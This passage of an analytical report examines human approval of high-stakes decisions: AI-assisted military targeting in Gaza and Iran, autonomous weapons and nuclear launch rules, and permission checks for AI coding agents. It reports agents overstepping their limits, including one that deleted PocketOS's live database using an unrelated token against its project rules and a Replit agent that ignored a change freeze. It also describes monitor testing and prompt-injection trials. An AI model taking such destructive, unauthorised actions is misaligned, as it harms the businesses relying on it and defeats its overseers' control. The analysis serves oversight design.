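The most detailed allegations about how people reviewed such targets come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man, although the reviewers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant,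 and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examine each target independently, and that officers assess proportionality for each strike.

If the officers' account is right, the review did very little to catch the likely errors. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male would not show that the software had mistaken him for a militant.

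Outsiders can't verify how long reviewers took, but there is better evidence that the thresholds rose. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it still followed the law. Under that limit, one such officer could have approved all three versions of the warehouse strike.

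### AI-supported targeting in 2026

The American military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven can cut strike planning from hours or days to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month.

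US officials have said that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps officers find points of interest.

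There are no reliable public figures for how long American officers spent on each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many officers work in parallel and planners can prepare targets months before a war.

On the first day, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of the military investigation, the cause was old intelligence that listed the school as a military site. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but officers missed the note and the relevant computer systems didn't share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials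 ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target data.

Human reviewers working from that data would have had little reason to object, Semafor notes, although comparing older and newer satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added. The 2015 instruction would not necessarily have exposed the error. It called for images less than 90 days old when estimating casualties, but specified that this didn't require anyone to update the intelligence database. An analyst could therefore comply by using a recent photograph of a target whose database label was out of date. Staff also had to identify the target again before attacking, but checking the same database again would only repeat the mistake.

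Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They may be right about the choice of target but overlook the effect of speed. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that people blamed the campaign's fast-moving start for the failure to verify the data, and Maven helped make that pace possible.

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to make strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early AI-supported targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

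### Whether approval still works at this speed

Suppose that 2% of proposed targets are wrong, and that a team can properly examine 50 targets a day and stop 80% of the wrong ones. One wrong strike then gets through every five days. If software raises the number of proposed targets to 1,000 a day and the team stays the same size, each target gets a twentieth of the time. If the catch rate then falls to 20%, 16 wrong strikes get through every day, which is 80 times as many from 20 times as many targets. Even if the software also halved the error rate, 8 a day would get through.

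Planners could use the hours that Maven saves to compare old and new satellite images, or software could compare them and send an officer the sites that have changed. Either would give the approver new information. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and other former officials said that the people overseeing the systems may be unable to keep up.

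An officer who approves targets at this pace can still refuse one, which nobody can do once a weapon selects its own targets. But the power to refuse protects people only if the officer has enough time and a source of information other than the one behind the recommendation. If the reports from Gaza are accurate, reviewers there had neither. In Minab, reviewers had no second source of information and may also have had too little time.

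Limiting how many targets each officer may approve in a day would protect the time for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends something similar for companies, though commanders would object that a limit lets real targets escape. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a pause could not help the children in Minab, but it would give analysts time to find other targets on the list that were based on equally old data.

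## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. The United States allows its military to use such weapons but requires senior officials to approve many of them first. It has also committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In both cases a mistake can be fatal, and the people responsible may have only minutes to avoid it.

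### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target, so a commander could exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and for how long to release a weapon. A weapon that can't keep to the intended time and area must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

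Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the ambiguities of the 2012 version unresolved. CNAS (2023), a think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations. The standard is vague, perhaps because it has to cover both a missile defence battery and a drone that hunts tanks, and it gives an officer little help in deciding whether a particular weapon meets it.

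The senior review requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testing is strict enough for the consequences of an unintended attack. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

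Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Weapon | Operator's role | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile fired at a particular group of tanks | Selects the targets | No |
| Local defence of bases or crewed vehicles and ships against fast or massed attacks, aimed only at objects | Can intervene and stop it | No |
| Defence of deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, aimed only at objects | Can intervene and stop it | No |
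| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons aimed only at objects | May have none | No |
| Other autonomous weapons, such as a drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | May have none | Yes |

As in the medical regulators' grid, the human's role helps determine the tier. A weapon does not need the senior review if an operator selects its targets. The type of target also matters, because no exemption for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. Reversibility is not one of the review criteria.

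The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

The directive was still in force in mid-2026, but Congress may turn parts of it into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the review process into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected, although the department's budget request would cut the office's funding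 by two-thirds.

In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust safeguards. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that guidance issued two months later set deadlines for the plan.

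### Why fast defences are exempt

The FDA treats urgency as a reason for more regulation, but the Pentagon exempts certain defensive weapons when an attack is urgent. An anti-ship missile may arrive within a minute or two of detection, and waiting for approval could get everyone on board killed.

The exemption also assumes that the target is an object. If a defensive system fires at a missile that turns out not to exist, it wastes an interceptor. But the software has to distinguish a missile from an aircraft with people in it, and the operator has very little time to catch a mistake.

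American Patriot air defence batteries made this mistake twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine years before the first version of the directive. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen on board.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications link that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified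 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A person approved that shot but had nothing to check the classification against. A short pause would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had really been a missile, the crew on the ground could have been killed during that pause.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on both losses in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

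### When the humans were wrong

More human control would not have prevented the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

The American military investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first considering the aircraft a possible threat. Fogarty concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. He judged that the captain had acted reasonably on the information he was given, and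 blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's inquiry confirmed that the airliner was climbing within its assigned airway. It also found that the American warships in the area had no equipment for monitoring civilian air traffic control frequencies other than the emergency channel. That equipment could have given the captain a source of information besides his crew's reports.

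Unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted a wrong classification, the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. Nobody knows whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, so the case is weak evidence for removing people. It does show that human control is little protection when the person deciding has four minutes and expects an attack.

### Fixed limits and the UN talks

The American directive grades weapons and lets officials approve most of them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and scale of use. Humans would also have to be able to supervise them and intervene in time. Missile defences could therefore remain legal, while a drone that targets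 soldiers would be banned even if it performed well in tests.

The Red Cross objects partly on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. This objection is closer to Sunstein's second meaning of irreversibility, a loss that nothing can replace, than to option value. A ban also doesn't depend on the judgment of a tired operator or an official under pressure to approve a weapon. But it would still apply if a machine someday killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

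Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a drone might need only a software update to start choosing its own targets.

In November 2026, countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, more than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but all 128 parties to the convention had to agree.

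The parties to a UN arms conference did not agree to start negotiating legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) adds that a group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding.

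### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to impose a fixed limit by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

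Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and that proper safeguards don't yet exist. He wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that the Pentagon's new contract language "made virtually no progress" on the company's two concerns.

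Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes two conflicting rulings:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.
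- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably rehear the case.

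These rulings concern procurement law and retaliation, and don't settle whether Claude could safely select targets. Allowing "any lawful use" also wouldn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. The directive permits autonomous weapons, and because it is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. Anthropic's limit would be firmer, but it binds only Anthropic, and the Pentagon can buy a different model.

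### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known example used to argue for keeping a person in nuclear decisions is that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warnings.

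Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and a second source to check. But his case proves less than people often claim. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Many of the details come from his own recollections years later. He also admitted that he hadn't been certain, and one correct judgment is little evidence of how often officers in his position would be right. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the Soviet response.

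In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and contains no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself. If Petrov had passed on the computer's warning, humans would still have decided whether to retaliate, but on false information. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

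American law is weaker than either commitment might suggest. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year says, but only as a statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's 2026 bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that this bill would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do.

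### Two people to launch, one to order

American rules don't allow anyone to handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. At least two authorised people must be present whenever someone has access to a weapon, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. These rules protect against a single person who is confused, malicious or mistaken.

The president, however, can order a nuclear attack alone. Advisers may object and officers must refuse an illegal order, but neither Congress nor the defense secretary has a veto. The officers who receive the order verify that it came from the president but do not judge whether it is wise. The casualty cut-offs for air strikes sent riskier decisions to more senior people, but no one ranks above the president to review a nuclear launch.

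Time pressure is the main justification for not requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. After officers detect the attack and brief the president, only a few minutes may remain to order retaliation before the missiles land. Getting a second approval could use up that time, especially if the other person is hard to reach.

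This justification is much weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would prohibit a president from ordering a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Opponents say this would weaken deterrence, because allies rely on the threat that America might use nuclear weapons first to stop an overwhelming conventional attack. Requiring one other official to agree would preserve more of that threat than requiring Congress to act, and would still prevent a president from starting a nuclear war alone.

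## Permission prompts for AI agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer, may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. An officer who approves an air strike knows that the decision is serious, but nearly all of the programmer's requests are for something harmless, so the programmer may stop reading them. Many companies therefore try to require approval only when an action could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, and to require it less often as an agent proves reliable.

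### How a system checks each action

A language model acts by generating structured requests, such as a command to run or a payment to make, which an ordinary program carries out. That program can check each request first, then allow it, refuse it or wait for a person to answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents' permissions, argues for deciding on each request at this point instead of giving the agent broad access at the start. *Agent-Native Applications* describes checkpoints where the agent pauses so that a person can clarify the task as well as approve or refuse a request.

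A typical grading looks like this:

| Action | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Proceeds | It changes nothing |
| Editing a file in the project | Proceeds, and the system logs the change | The user can restore the earlier version |
| Deleting stored data | Needs approval | There may be no other copy |
| Making a payment | Needs approval | The recipient may not return the money |
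| Messaging someone outside the organisation | Needs approval | The recipient may read it at once |
| Changing permissions | Needs approval | A wrong setting can make other harmful actions possible |

The type of action is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. Reading a file that contains a password changes nothing, but the agent might then use the password. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation. A rule that allowed clicks but blocked deletions would therefore do little to restrain an agent that works through menus and buttons.

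### Singapore's guidance for agents

In January 2026 Singapore launched official guidance for companies that use agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes as the first of its kind. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

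- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

In the framework, as in Zhu and Cai's work, an action's reversibility depends partly on its wider effects. For example, a change to a database may be hard to reverse if it commits the company to a sale.

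IMDA also advises companies to enforce approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction in its prompt. For example, Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but the system did not enforce this, so the agent could still act.

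Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the framework's case studies, can read files without asking. A user's approval of file edits lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can be permanent for that command or project. These durations seem the wrong way round, because a shell command can destroy far more than an edit can. CodeBuddy reduces the danger by asking again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

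Dayos, an automation company, provides one of the few published figures on how much of an agent's work is hard to undo. Its agent handles internal IT requests, which the company sorts into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | Dayos's grading | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Low severity, fully reversible | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a selection |
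| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Proposes a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes | High severity, limited reversibility | Nothing |

The 10% comes from Dayos's grading of its own requests and doesn't measure the share of actions that are irreversible. One request can involve many actions, most of which may only read information. The tiers also depend on severity and on whether a person could realistically review each step. Human involvement therefore helps set the tier, as it does in the medical regulators' grid, but the direction of the effect is unclear. If nobody has time to review a type of request, a company could use that as a reason either to keep the agent away from it or to let the agent act alone.

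Calling access requests "fully reversible" is also an overstatement. If the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, the company can revoke that access after the next audit, but the person may have copied the files by then.

### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder gave an account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion happened as follows:

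1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains.
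4. It used the token to send a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume that held the live data, along with its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

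Whether the action was reversible depended on how the request reached Railway. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the hosting company's side, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and recovering the data couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms' Saturday.

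As a safeguard, PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. Afterwards it generated a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list shows that the rules were available to the model, but a model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted.

An ordinary permission prompt might not have helped much, because it could have shown the user a line of code identifying the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with no sign that it held every customer's bookings. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. Typing the name would be better than clicking "approve", provided the name shows what the volume contains.

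A more limited token would have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that Railway's tokens gave access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS thought it had stored a token for managing domains, so it had no reason to keep the token away from the agent.

The 48-hour delay would probably have been the most useful safeguard, because it didn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion. Railway announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the delay now covers requests from programs too.

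### Replacing most prompts with an automated check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change and presents evidence for it.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a separate AI model judges whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check covers most actions other than reading files and editing the current project. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Reversibility therefore helps determine what the software blocks, and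 a person becomes involved mainly when the agent can't find another way.

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate doesn't prove this. If 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The rejected plans are weak evidence too, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. The same problem affects IMDA's advice to watch for reviewers who rarely overrule an agent, since the reviewers may be careless or the agent may rarely be wrong. Measuring what share of dangerous requests a reviewer catches requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

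### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the system replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers gave the same commands to the automated check.

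The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
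| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to allow a command would stop 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the check alone to just 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, where their help would have mattered most. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6.

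The rule from the invoice example shows when human review is worthwhile. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and looking at each prompt costs 10 cents of a programmer's time. With no automated check, human review is worthwhile if a dangerous action would cost more than about $7,400. With the check, the threshold rises to about $175,000 because the person stops so few additional commands.

Few programming projects have that much at stake in a typical command, though work on a company's live customer database might. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if reviewers are more careful than the testers were.

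The testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50, which could explain part of the decline. Even early in a session, about five in six dangerous commands got through, so reducing the number of prompts might help but wouldn't by itself make these testers good reviewers.

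### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers are comfortable letting agents run for hours. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own company's records were at risk. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well people catch subtle mistakes. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people are consistently good at spotting them.

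These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how programmers perform at work. Still, programmers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the check. The programmer Simon Willison was persuaded that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

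The check may do somewhat worse on real mistakes. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The company has since strengthened the check, so the current rate may be lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user can help here because they know what they meant. Asking "Did you want to delete last year's bookings?" gives the software information it lacks. A prompt that shows a line of code and asks whether to run it mostly tests the user's ability to read code.

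False alarms also matter because people tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The earlier post reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000, or about 40. The agent could deal with most of these by trying another approach.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running with the check. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, so the true success rate could be higher than the upper bound of about 0.4% that the rule of three gives for 720 independent attempts. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises that bound to about 4%. That is still a good result, though an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed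 only once.

### Harm in real sessions

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and assessed how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 corresponded to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company.

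Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures come from people doing their own work, and they support the experiment's result.

However, the comparison has serious selection problems. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind them. The two methods could therefore lead to the same amount of harm and still have very different percentages. For example, there might be 100,000 sessions of each kind, with 63 cases of serious harm among the flagged sessions in each group. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 of the automated sessions, perhaps because these run longer, the share would be 2.4%.

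Users also chose which mode to use. Someone working on a live database, where mistakes are more serious in either mode, may prefer to approve each command, as Anthropic recommends. The automated sessions could therefore look safer partly because they involved less risky work.

Manual approval also doesn't mean a person saw every command. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let certain shell commands run without asking. Most of these users had rules so broad that in practice they allowed almost anything, so some harmful commands in the manual sessions may have run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off, though these presumably don't count as manual approval. The comparison shows manual approval as people actually use it, which is what matters for choosing a default, but it understates what a careful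 reviewer could do.

### Making actions reversible

A company can also change the action itself so that a mistake does less damage. Suppose that a wrong deletion would cost a company $100,000, but that restoring the data within 48 hours costs only $500. If a person catches 13.6% of wrong deletions before they happen, as the testers did, the average loss per wrong deletion falls to $86,400. If a delay lets someone notice and undo 95% of them, it falls to

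0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,475.

The delay also needs nobody's attention until something goes wrong. As with the wrong payments, though, someone has to notice the error, and people may not miss an archive of old invoices until the next tax return. The company should therefore base the length of the delay on how soon people are likely to use the data.

Backups can let people undo errors they notice later, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. The agent could delete PocketOS's ordinary backups because they were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now also delays deleting backups. The damage can be worse if nobody has a usable copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

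An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets an agent work on a copy. The agent can delete everything there without affecting the original, and a person can inspect the finished work before anyone uses it. Railway's website similarly collects proposed changes so the user can review them all before they take effect. The reviewer checks the outcome once instead of approving each command, and can see what would change instead of predicting it from code.

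Isolation takes effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks that need access to a network or the main computer break the isolation. Isolation also has to cover passwords and tokens. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but a token it found gave it access to the live system.

These measures can also help grade actions more precisely. A command that discards changes to a project is harmless if there are none, but it may destroy a day's work if the programmer hasn't saved the changes in version control. Anthropic's check now inspects the project's state before evaluating such a command. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private place, since the destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak.

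Some actions remain hard to reverse whatever a company does. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, but not if the recipient needs an answer in five. It also can't undo a leak of confidential data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if something goes wrong. In Anthropic's auto mode, the automated check should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do this have to leave that mode or run the command themselves.

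## How well human reviewers catch errors

The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, had little at stake. Researchers have also tested doctors, recruiters and airport screeners, who have more reason to be careful. The results matter to any scheme that adds human reviewers as the stakes rise.

Reviewers make two opposite kinds of error, and the same person can make both. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a machine's wrong answers, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject its right ones.

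### Physicians and a failing heart-sound classifier

In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy dropped from about 81% to about 58%.

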